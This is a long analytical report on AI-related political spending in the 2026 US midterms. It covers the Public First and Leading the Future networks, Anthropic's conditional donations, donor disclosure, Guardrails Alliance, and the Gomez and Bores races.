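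Lieu suggested a possible compromise. Many Democrats had recently voted for a children's online-safety bill whose federal privacy standards were a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter. A similar floor for AI would guarantee some protection everywhere, but it would not resolve the industry's complaint, because companies would still face different rules in different states. To end the patchwork, Congress would have to set a ceiling that states could not exceed, and how much protection people lost would depend on how strict that ceiling was. Moffatt and Vlasto have spent much more effort arguing for a single standard than saying how strict it should be.

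## The case for matching it with pro-regulation money

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First in November 2025 to protect legislators who regulate AI from committees like Leading the Future. Their case begins with public support for regulation. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the network in February, it cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But a legislator who writes an AI law may have most of the public on their side and still face millions of dollars in attack ads that nobody answers, so it is safer to avoid the subject. Public First offers to pay for ads that respond to those attacks. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards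 group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth gave a second reason for a rival fund. On this view, the money helps even when the candidate it supports loses, because a fight between two large committees draws attention to AI. The more the public cares about AI when voting, the more politicians have to follow voters rather than donors on the issue.

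The network's advertising fits the first reason better than the second. Koltai found that its ads, like Leading the Future's, often don't mention AI. Its Texas ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred took different attitudes to Trump, and neither mentioned AI. Ads like these could not make voters think about AI, though reporting on the fight may have. Carson also said in June that the political risk now lay in ignoring public demand for safeguards. If he is right, legislators need his protection less than the founding argument assumes.

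### Where the money came from and where it went

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit, is the centre of the network and is tied to three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First PAC, mainly collects money for the other two. By Koltai's count of the filings available just before the election, the non-profit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC.

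Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, around the time of the New York primary. If that total is right, about $60 million came from donors other than Anthropic, which had given $20 million by then. Carson told CNBC that those donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

The publicly named donors gave directly to the super PACs. Public First (2026) reported to the FEC that Public First PAC raised $3,410,150 between April and June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its employees gave $3,154,900 of that, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of Molly White's spending tracker. The largest staff gifts came from Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000) and Jan Leike ($400,000). A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee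 gave $5,000. Earlier in the year, Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000.

The tracker lists $23.3 million of independent expenditures by the network across 14 races. Only $838,300 opposed a candidate, which is consistent with the network's promise of defence. More than half of the total, $13.2 million, supported Alex Bores, the only candidate against whom Leading the Future had run a prominent attack campaign. The other $10 million or so was spent on candidates Leading the Future had not targeted. The network supported two of them who work on AI policy in Congress: Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

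Most of the recipients got the same kind of early support that Leading the Future gave its own allies. This does not refute Carson, because a large fund can discourage attacks without being spent. But his promise to stand by a legislator under attack had only one real test, the race that Bores lost.

### What candidates had to answer

In February 2026, Public First Action prepared a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the questionnaire asked about transparency, protecting children, effects on workers, national security, whistleblowers, and how to divide regulation between Washington and the states. The group also wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic.

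The questions covered many topics, and a Republican could apparently earn the network's support on child safety or China without sharing its view of state AI laws. The network's first ad, in Tennessee, praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second bill would write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his executive order against state AI laws. This was an odd choice for a first ad, because Public First opposes most efforts to override those laws. Defending Our Values advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska because he wanted to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips.

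In July, Public First Action started a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it planned ads for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of semiconductors, and for members who had kept preemption out of the annual defence bill. The second group had taken a risk by going against their own president.

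### Anthropic's gifts and the ban on election use

Anthropic, the largest known donor to the non-profit Public First Action, gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. If the $80 million total announced in June is accurate, the July gift raised the total to at least $100 million, of which Anthropic supplied up to two-fifths.

The February announcement did not mention a ban on election use, and Bloomberg reported the gift that day under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). By April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* described the money as earmarked so that it could not influence federal elections. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) stated the condition in full, saying that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence the election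 of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Anthropic may have imposed the ban from the start, but the public learned of it later.

The ban keeps the company's own dollars out of ads that ask people to vote for or against someone. It does much less to stop the company's gift from increasing the network's election budget, because money is interchangeable. Suppose other donors give a non-profit $60 million without conditions, and it plans to spend $20 million on staff, polling and public education and $40 million on elections. If a company then gives $20 million for education only, the non-profit can spend all $60 million on elections without breaking the condition. The gift would have no effect on election spending only if the non-profit had never planned to spend its own money on education.

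Tax law adds to the effect. A 501(c)(4)'s main purpose cannot be politics, so the more the group spends on education, the more it can spend on elections. Anthropic's $40 million could therefore allow the group to spend tens of millions of dollars from other donors on campaigns.

Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. The Tennessee ad praised bills by a senator who was running for governor. A non-profit can classify that as issue advertising, though many viewers would consider it a campaign ad. No public record shows which donor paid for it.

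The network's final total raises the same problem. By its own count, it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit, which is more than Leading the Future's $54 million. But by their last filings before the election, the three super PACs had received about $24 million from the non-profit and roughly $4 million from individuals. Late transfers and gifts to other groups may explain part of the gap. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports one such gift, $3 million to a super PAC for the California candidate Scott Wiener. The rest of the gap may be the non-profit's own issue advertising, which Anthropic's gifts could lawfully have paid for. The network has published no accounts that would settle this.

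Amodei's personal gift had no such condition. He gave $1 million on 4 May to Public First PAC, which was free to use it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). That quarter the committee sent $3.3 million to the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily for Bores. The committee had only $493,550 left at the end of June, so most of the money from Amodei and his staff must have gone to Jobs and Democracy. The filing that named him came out on 15 July, three weeks after New York voted.

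Anthropic also formed a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, in April. It can give directly to candidates of both parties, with money from employees who may contribute up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The ban on election use covers only one of several ways that money from Anthropic and its people can reach the 2026 campaign.

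### Anthropic's commercial interest

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself and hold back competitors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. It treats Anthropic's share, like the money from OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, as an attempt to buy preferred policies.

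Anthropic does have a lot to gain. It and OpenAI compete for customers, staff and investors, and in 2026 both were planning to go public. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story that discloses Anthropic's financial support for NPR, quotes White as saying the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two. Individual donors also have a stake. McHugh notes in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that early work in AI made many people in the safety movement rich, and that Anthropic's share sale could give them far more to spend.

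Anthropic replied to the charge in its February announcement. It denied that the policies were for its own benefit, since effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also said that transparency duties should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt small companies. That is a good answer to the usual capture argument, that a large company welcomes fixed costs its small rivals cannot afford.

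This answer is weaker where the rivals are large. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring one would cost it little and would stop competitors from saving money by not having one. The advantage is limited, since OpenAI and Google publish frameworks too. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on chips and measures against "distillation", the training of one model on another's output. Both would handicap Chinese competitors, and the second would protect Anthropic's own product from copying. Both may be justified on national security grounds, but the company goes too far when it claims to have no commercial interest in the policies it supports.

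Anthropic's July proposals would restrict the company more. They included independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and eventually a government power to slow or block releases. As a leading developer, Anthropic would be one of the first companies that power would affect. But proposing strict rules carries little risk while Congress is passing none. The blocking power was not among the four priorities Anthropic listed for Public First in February or the questionnaire topics Axios reported. Public First funded candidates who had to meet milder demands than those Anthropic publicly advocates.

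Leading the Future's donors have interests at least as direct. The RAISE Act's heaviest duties fall on Brockman's company, OpenAI. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, and Brockman describes his gifts as personal, which separates him from his company in the same way that Amodei's gift does. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI as well as in startups, so it would gain from preemption across much of its portfolio. On paper, the policies Anthropic supports would cost it more than a light national standard would cost Leading the Future's donors. That counts a little against the idea that Anthropic is simply buying favours, but neither side's policies are close to becoming law.

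Politico polling cited by McHugh found that Americans do not notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, told both companies in his victory speech that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Public First has to persuade politicians like Lasher that its money is different, which is harder because its best-known donor is Anthropic.

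### Unnamed donors in a campaign for transparency

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue. Transformer, a newsletter generally friendly to AI safety rules, pointed out in April that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs without naming the donors. Anthropic was the non-profit's only disclosed donor, and its money could not be used for elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from somebody else.

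By the eve of the election, the same reasoning applied to all of the roughly $24 million that the non-profit had given to the three super PACs. Because of the condition that keeps Anthropic out of elections, the network's main source of election money is entirely anonymous. Voters could find out, at least after the primary, that Amodei gave $1 million, but they could not find out who funded the non-profit's contributions.

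Leading the Future did better on disclosure. Its super PACs named their donors, and Transformer found in April that its non-profit, Build American AI, was not passing money to them. But there were gaps here too. Perplexity, which may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer, citing general policy. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was raising the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". That is a reason to raise money, but it doesn't explain why the donors should be secret. Cohen, who gave under his own name, told Transformer that using a non-profit in this way "seems pretty standard".

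Public First could defend its donors' anonymity better than it has. AI companies publish safety information so that outsiders can judge whether a model is dangerous, and a donor list serves a different purpose. Some donors may also work for companies whose executives fund the other side, and may fear for their jobs. But Public First asks voters to trust it because its opponents hide their real aims, and anonymous money weakens that appeal. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules for everyone, which would apply to both networks.

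### How far apart the networks are

CNBC found that the differences between the two networks are subtler than the labels "pro" and "anti" regulation suggest. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. Leading the Future accepts the final RAISE Act, and Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Neither network is campaigning to stop AI, and NDTV Profit calls both "unabashed promoters of AI".

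| Issue | Leading the Future | Public First | How far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Wants one national standard in place of differing state rules | Opposes it unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Far, on what must come first |
| Transparency | Accepts the final RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks | Top priority, for developers of the most powerful models | Close on current law |
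| Audits | Not among its stated aims | Not among its February priorities, though Anthropic wants independent evaluation | Unclear |
| Child safety | Supports protections online | Supports them, and advertised for Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act | Close |

Public First responds that it supports tighter rules than its rival, Sledge reports. The history of the RAISE Act supports this, since Leading the Future accepted only the weakened version. Hashim and Irwin also write that Leading the Future backed preemption without an equivalent federal standard, which Public First says it would oppose. Both groups can say they want a federal law while disagreeing about how strict it should be.

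After the election the gap on preemption seems to have grown. *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises a Public First memo on the network's aims for 2027. These include federal AI laws that would leave states free to make their own rules, which would preserve the patchwork of state laws that Leading the Future was formed to end. In July, Carson had been willing to let a comprehensive federal law replace state laws. The memo may be an opening position in negotiations, or the network may have concluded that it no longer needed to make that concession.

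## The case for campaigning against AI money itself

When both networks advertise in a race, voters see two sets of commercials paid for with technology fortunes, and often neither mentions AI. A third group of campaigners wants to tell voters who is paying. They believe the AI industry is now so unpopular that a candidate can lose because of its support, if voters know about it. They see no need to raise as much money as the industry does, because its spending can be the campaign issue.

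### Turning the money into a liability

Leading the Future usually avoids mentioning AI in its commercials. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended this in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), saying the group was "trying to be helpful in a campaign". Its advertisements must name the committee that paid for them, but viewers learn nothing about AI investors from a name like Think Big. An opponent who explains who is behind the name can turn the advertisement against the candidate it praises.

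Adam Green, a co-founder of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, told Wimbish of *The American Prospect* that the aim was to turn the volume of the industry's spending "from an asset to a liability". He cited Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, in which Elon Musk spent heavily. Green said the money motivated people to vote against Musk's candidate, who lost.

Several groups collect the information such a campaign needs. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project opened a library of AI super PAC advertisements, which held more than 175 by August (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, built a tracker of Leading the Future's spending. At launch it covered 21 races, and the three candidates who had benefited most were all Democrats (Common Dreams, *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered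 With AI Industry’s*).

The campaigners' main evidence that voters would care is a poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group whose board includes Green. About three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs of AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. The sponsor had a stake in the answer, and the question left out everything else a voter knows about a candidate, including party.

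### Whose money

These campaigners do not all object to the same money. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that has taken the idea furthest, objects to Leading the Future, and in New York it supported the same candidate as Public First. Green's complaint about Anthropic was tactical. He said the company lacked "clean hands" to warn voters about AI companies that hide behind health care advertisements. Senator Bernie Sanders's demand in September 2026 was similarly limited. He asked AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack supporters of strict rules, but did not mention super PACs that help those supporters.

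Other critics object to both networks, or to super PACs in general. Common Dreams reported that Warren Gunnels, a senior Sanders aide, wanted to ban super PACs. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls some of them "corporate supremacist". Claypool (2026), *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, uses the term for committees that put their business backers' interests above any party or candidate, and so spend in both parties' primaries. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* lists Fairshake (crypto), Leading the Future (AI) and Win for America (online betting).

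AI and other large technology companies supplied $60 million of the $517 million in federal election spending that corporations had reported by the end of March 2026, according to Public Citizen. Crypto companies supplied $189 million. These totals omit personal gifts like the Brockmans'. The corporate total was already higher than in the whole 2024 cycle, and Public Citizen later raised it to about $650 million.

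Public First also works in both parties' primaries, and its best-known donor, Anthropic, is an AI company, but Public Citizen did not put it on the list. Public Citizen mentioned Anthropic's gift as an example of money missing from federal disclosures. Whether Public First belongs on the list depends on whether Anthropic is pursuing its own interests, which is the question the two networks' critics dispute.

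Voters may not make the distinction either. The poll question referred to super PACs backed by "AI companies or their executives", which describes Public First as well as Leading the Future. Leading the Future had already run advertisements attacking Bores for the support he received from rival AI committees, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Some candidates try to avoid the problem by refusing AI money. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged all Democrats to reject contributions from AI billionaires. But a pledge can only cover contributions to the campaign, and a candidate cannot stop a super PAC from running advertisements. The candidate can only disavow the help publicly, as the Tech Oversight Project's coalition asked five Democrats to do.

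Two campaigners from the progressive group Make the Road Action argued in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times) that rejecting the industry's money helped candidates win. That is hard to establish, because the industry rarely wants to fund candidates who run against it.

### What Guardrails Alliance did

Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two Democratic operatives, launched the super PAC Guardrails Alliance on 18 June 2026, five days before New York's primary. Thomas had previously run UltraViolet, a gender-justice organisation. The super PAC's funders included two unions (the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors), the Working Families Party and UltraViolet's political arm. Current and former OpenAI employees also gave money, as did John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC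 has a sister 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Guardrails Action.

The group said it had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. "This is not about matching them dollar for dollar," Thomas said, as quoted in The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). But the group's first federal report showed nearly $400,000 in the bank at the end of June, compared with Leading the Future's $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The $5 million may have included pledges or money held by Guardrails Action.

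Its first $250,000 paid for two videos supporting Bores, one with the message that "AI oligarchs" were spending millions to buy the seat. By the primary it had spent $285,000 on him. In October it announced $1.2 million in digital and streaming advertisements against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and a Los Angeles Democrat, Jimmy Gomez. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) described all three as backed by Leading the Future.

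The group's reported spending, including about $300,000 in support of Gomez's opponent, was less than $2 million, a small fraction of what either of the two big networks spent.

### Jimmy Gomez's defeat

Gomez had represented California's 34th district, which runs from Koreatown to East Los Angeles, since 2017. California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, so Gomez could face another Democrat in November, which made the seat difficult for him to hold even though it was safe for his party. David Kim, a challenger from the left, came within six points of him in 2020 and three in 2022, according to The Intercept (2025), and lost again in 2024.

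Kim then endorsed Angela Gonzales-Torres, a 31-year-old counsellor for formerly incarcerated students and a former neighbourhood council president. Justice Democrats, the group that helped elect Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, endorsed her in September 2025. In the group's video, she promised to take no money from corporate PACs or the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, according to Common Dreams' *Progressive Group Supports Angela Gonzales-Torres' Primary Challenge to AIPAC-Backed Jimmy Gomez*. She also attacked Gomez over about $500,000 in crypto money. The crypto industry's Protect Progress had spent $511,329 in the district in 2024, according to ProPublica's *California's 34th District House Race*. Her campaign against his donors was under way months before Guardrails Alliance existed.

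Then came the scandal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | The *New York Post* reports that Gomez kissed a congressional aide in 2023 |
| 17 August | The House Ethics Committee announces an inquiry into alleged sexual misconduct |
| 19 August | Lawyers for a woman accuse Gomez of sexual harassment and assault |
| 28 August | The elections website Ballotpedia lists the race as a battleground |
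| 7 October | Guardrails Alliance announces its advertisements |
| 3 November | Gonzales-Torres wins |
| Later in November | The Ethics Committee reports "substantial evidence" of misconduct, and Gomez announces his resignation |

Gomez denied breaking the law or House rules, though he admitted "personal mistakes outside my marriage". He stopped giving interviews and appearing at campaign events. A week before the vote, the Los Angeles Times' *Allegations against Rep. Jimmy Gomez fuel momentum for DSA-backed challenger Gonzales-Torres* (2026) described his re-election as in peril because of the allegations.

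Gonzales-Torres led 59 per cent to 41 in the early count, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California House District 34*. Guardrails Alliance could count this as a success, and the *In These Times* article listed Gomez among the Democrats who lost after they "cozied up to Big Tech", without mentioning the ethics inquiry. But the inquiry alone could explain the defeat of an incumbent who had nearly lost the seat four years earlier, and Ballotpedia had called the race competitive almost six weeks before the advertisements were announced.

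Israel is another explanation for Gomez's loss. Truthout's *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California* reported that he had $2.6 million in support from AIPAC and had opposed restricting arms sales to Israel, while Gonzales-Torres condemned the war in Gaza. The Democratic Socialists of America also backed her, and at least six of the candidates it endorsed won seats in Congress that day.

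It is also unclear how much AI money there was to expose. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $712,000 from pro-safety super PACs against Gomez and $300,000 for Gonzales-Torres, but no spending by industry super PACs in the district. Leading the Future's backing may have been only an endorsement. The tracker also shows industry committees spending $599,280 on Jimmy Panetta and $400,130 on Jay Obernolte, two other California incumbents who kept their seats. Their victories show that incumbents can win with industry support when nobody makes an issue of it, but not that exposure would fail, because neither appears to have faced a campaign like the one against Gomez.

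Gonzales-Torres wanted to halt new data centres until federal standards were in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your guide to the California Congressional District 34 race* (2026). Her victory statement, which named AIPAC first, said that Los Angeles did not belong to "Crypto or Big AI". Hostility to AI money seems to have been one part of a broader case that Gomez answered to his donors.

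### When there is no recipient to expose

The argument is easiest to apply when the industry has a candidate in the race, as Musk did in Wisconsin. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores without backing another candidate. The winner, Micah Lasher, had at least $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg and disowned both AI networks. Voters angry at the AI industry had no industry-backed candidate to vote against and could only reward Bores for being attacked.

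Bores lost to Lasher, 35 per cent to 39. Guardrails Alliance spent far too little, compared with the nearly $19 million from other AI-focused committees, for the result to show the effect of its message alone. Still, the result suggests that exposing AI money cannot be relied on to save a candidate under attack. Bores, however, told Jenkins that the race had brought a "minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics.

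Thomas and her allies have a longer-term answer. Guardrails Alliance planned to follow Leading the Future from race to race and create bad publicity for its donors whenever it attacked a candidate. This could protect legislators if it made donors reluctant to give, and there is some sign that it has. Curi reported that Greg Brockman withdrew his $25 million after pressure from tech workers. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) also linked the networks' low general-election spending to public backlash, though Leading the Future had always preferred primaries. But a donor's later withdrawal doesn't help legislators the industry has already attacked.

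### A super PAC against super PACs

Guardrails Alliance raises money under the same rules as the committees it attacks, and it too has an affiliated non-profit. That is consistent if its supporters object to the AI industry's aims, but harder to defend if they think unlimited spending is wrong in itself.

Public Citizen avoids the difficulty by seeking changes in the law, including the Abolish Super PACs Act, the DISCLOSE Act and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. Any limit on gifts to super PACs would have to overcome the *SpeechNow* ruling, and an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. Supporters of Guardrails Alliance can fairly argue that legislators under attack cannot wait for these changes.

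Thomas defends the group by pointing to its donors. She said in July that the people who build AI want guardrails while those who profit from it want immunity. The two groups of people overlap, since OpenAI pays many employees partly in shares, and O'Farrell was a partner in the firm that is Leading the Future's largest donor. But the group's launch funders included unions and membership organisations, which neither big network can claim. If it reached its $15 million target with larger gifts from technology workers, it would start to look like a smaller Public First.

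### Republican primaries

Guardrails Alliance has not tried the tactic in a Republican primary. Flint and Feely were already their party's nominees when it attacked them. Flint lost in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere.

Industry-backed candidates did well in Republican primaries. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, records that Leading the Future's candidate in Texas's 19th district won his runoff by 66 per cent to 34. Ty Masterson won the nomination for governor of Kansas after the network spent $800,000 on him. These results are weak evidence of how Republicans would respond to a campaign against the money, and Trump's endorsement often matters more in such races than any committee's.

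The poll offers some encouragement, since about three in five Republicans said AI funding would make them less likely to support a candidate. But Republican primary voters have little reason to trust that message from a committee funded by teachers' unions and the Working Families Party. Holzman reports in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers* that after the election, Thomas's group sent its advice on AI and data centres to every Democratic office in Congress.

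A conservative group might do better. Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) announced a coalition whose policy council includes the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance. The group published a poll that it said showed siding with large technology companies over families was politically toxic, and it promised to spend at least $10 million on advocacy.

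In some Republican races, AI money would be awkward for either side to expose. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, while Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. A rival who attacked Donalds for taking the AI industry's help would have had to explain which part of the industry was helping him and what it wanted.

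## Alex Bores and the New York primary of June 2026

Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who had been in Congress since 1992, announced on 2 September 2025 that he would retire. His district covers the middle of Manhattan, including the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side, Midtown and Chelsea, and he won more than 80 per cent of the vote there in 2024. Open safe seats are rare, so many candidates quickly entered the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026.

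Leading the Future and Public First mostly worked in different races, but in New York they spent millions for and against Alex Bores. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said it was the only contest so far in which the two sides of the AI industry had fought each other (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

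### The candidates

Alex Bores had represented part of the Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. Before that he was a data scientist at Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. He says he left because Palantir agreed to help the first Trump administration with immigration enforcement. In the Assembly he sponsored the RAISE Act, and he made AI regulation a large part of his campaign for Congress.

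Micah Lasher was a first-term Assembly member representing the Upper West Side. He had worked for Nadler years earlier, and Nadler endorsed him on 9 February 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also supported him.

Two other candidates were better known nationally. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had a large following on social media and argued that he could reach young people whom the Democratic Party was losing. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, promised to serve a single term and spend it trying to impeach Donald Trump.

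The four disagreed about very little. When a *New Yorker* reporter asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher differed, he could not. They differed little on AI either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

### How Bores became a target

Leading the Future began its campaign against Bores in November 2025, about a month after he entered the race. The Effective Altruism Forum post *consider supporting alex bores* quotes his campaign telling supporters that the network had pledged $10 million to defeat him "before he ever sets foot in Congress". This is a partisan account from a campaign trying to raise money. The network's reported spending later reached about four-fifths of that amount.

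Bores consistently presented the pledge as an attempt at intimidation. On primary night he told supporters that powerful people had decided to "make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

The forum post also argued that if the industry defeated Bores, other politicians would conclude that standing up to AI companies ends careers, so people who cared about AI safety should support him wherever they lived. State legislators do not normally have a national donor base, but the industry's threat helped build one for Bores.

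Some of those donors worked for AI companies. By early June, Transformer had counted 56 contributions to Bores from Anthropic employees, totaling $186,000 and averaging about $3,300, close to the legal limit. Google employees had given him $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500, although OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks. Including smaller sums from Microsoft and Meta staff, employees of the five companies gave about $357,000, roughly a tenth of the $3.65 million he had raised by 3 June.

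It is unclear how much of that money Bores raised because of the attacks. Conway had raised $6.6 million and Schlossberg $3.9 million without being targets, while Lasher had raised $2.6 million. Some of the AI employees would probably have given to the RAISE Act's sponsor anyway.

### What the advertisements said

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, ran the advertisements. After the early one against the RAISE Act, it ran a television and digital advertisement in January 2026 about Bores's work at Palantir, claiming that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the federal agency carrying out Trump's deportations, so the accusation could be especially damaging in a Manhattan Democratic primary.

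Bores's lawyers sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging "false and defamatory statements". City & State (2026) reported that Think Big kept the advertisement running. In a statement carried by the television station KEYT, Bores said he had quit over the ICE contract, "choosing principle over my career and millions of dollars". He accused the network's backers of profiting from the contract themselves.

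The accusation had some basis, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors. The forum post went further, saying the attacks came from a committee "sponsored by Palantir". The filings do not support that claim, since Lonsdale's company gave to the network's Republican arm and not to Think Big.

The post also claimed that the network's advertisements avoided AI because its position was so unpopular. An early advertisement did discuss the RAISE Act, but the later change of subject is consistent with this explanation. The same donors were paying for pro-MAGA advertisements in Republican primaries, so they are unlikely to have attacked Bores over ICE out of concern for immigrants.

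By June the attacks had shifted to Bores's supporters. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* that three of the five commercials in one break of a televised debate on 4 June were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Another, supporting him, had a robotic voice introducing itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump’s megadonors". When the debate resumed, Bores told viewers that he was nothing like the man in the advertisements and was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well".

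Lasher replied that Bores was telling only half the story, because Anthropic was spending $1 million to elect him and "a crypto billionaire" was spending $3.5 million. Schlossberg called Bores's proposals "a dream come true" for technology companies. Lasher's claim about Anthropic was inaccurate, because the company had barred the use of its gifts in elections and Public First's Democratic arm had already spent about $3 million, three times his figure. But Bores was asking voters to resent AI money while benefiting from a good deal of it, and his rivals would have had a much weaker argument without Public First's support for him.

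### Counting the money

Committees report this spending on the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), which gives a running total for each race. The total restarts every January, so the 2026 figures below exclude Think Big's spending in December 2025.

| Date | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores | Other committees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nearly $120,000 | – | – | City & State |
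| January 2026 | $326,000 on the Palantir advertisement | – | – | City & State |
| 14 February | $1.22 million in 2026 | – | – | FEC |
| 4 June | $4.17 million | $3.01 million | For Bores: You Can Push Back, $1.90 million; Dream NYC, $0.58 million | Transformer |
| 10 June | $6.47 million in 2026 | $3.90 million | – | FEC, FEC |
| Whole race | $8.16 million | About $13.2 million, or $15.03 million on Transformer's count | For Bores: Guardrails Alliance, $285,000. For Lasher: a Bloomberg-backed super PAC, $10 million | Transformer, Transformer, NOTUS |

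Spending against Bores came to $8.16 million, according to filings collected in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and news reports rounded this figure to $8 million. In his statement after the defeat, Bores put it at "over $10 million", which is closer to the original pledge than to the filings.

Published totals for spending on Bores's side range from $13 million to $19 million, mostly because they cover different committees. NOTUS counted only Public First, whose spending in the race went through Jobs and Democracy PAC. Rogelberg's $19 million covers every committee that favours stricter AI rules, including You Can Push Back, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance.

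Sources also disagree about how much Jobs and Democracy spent for Bores. Transformer reports $15.03 million, while Molly White's tracker lists $13.2 million. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First after subtracting Think Big's share.

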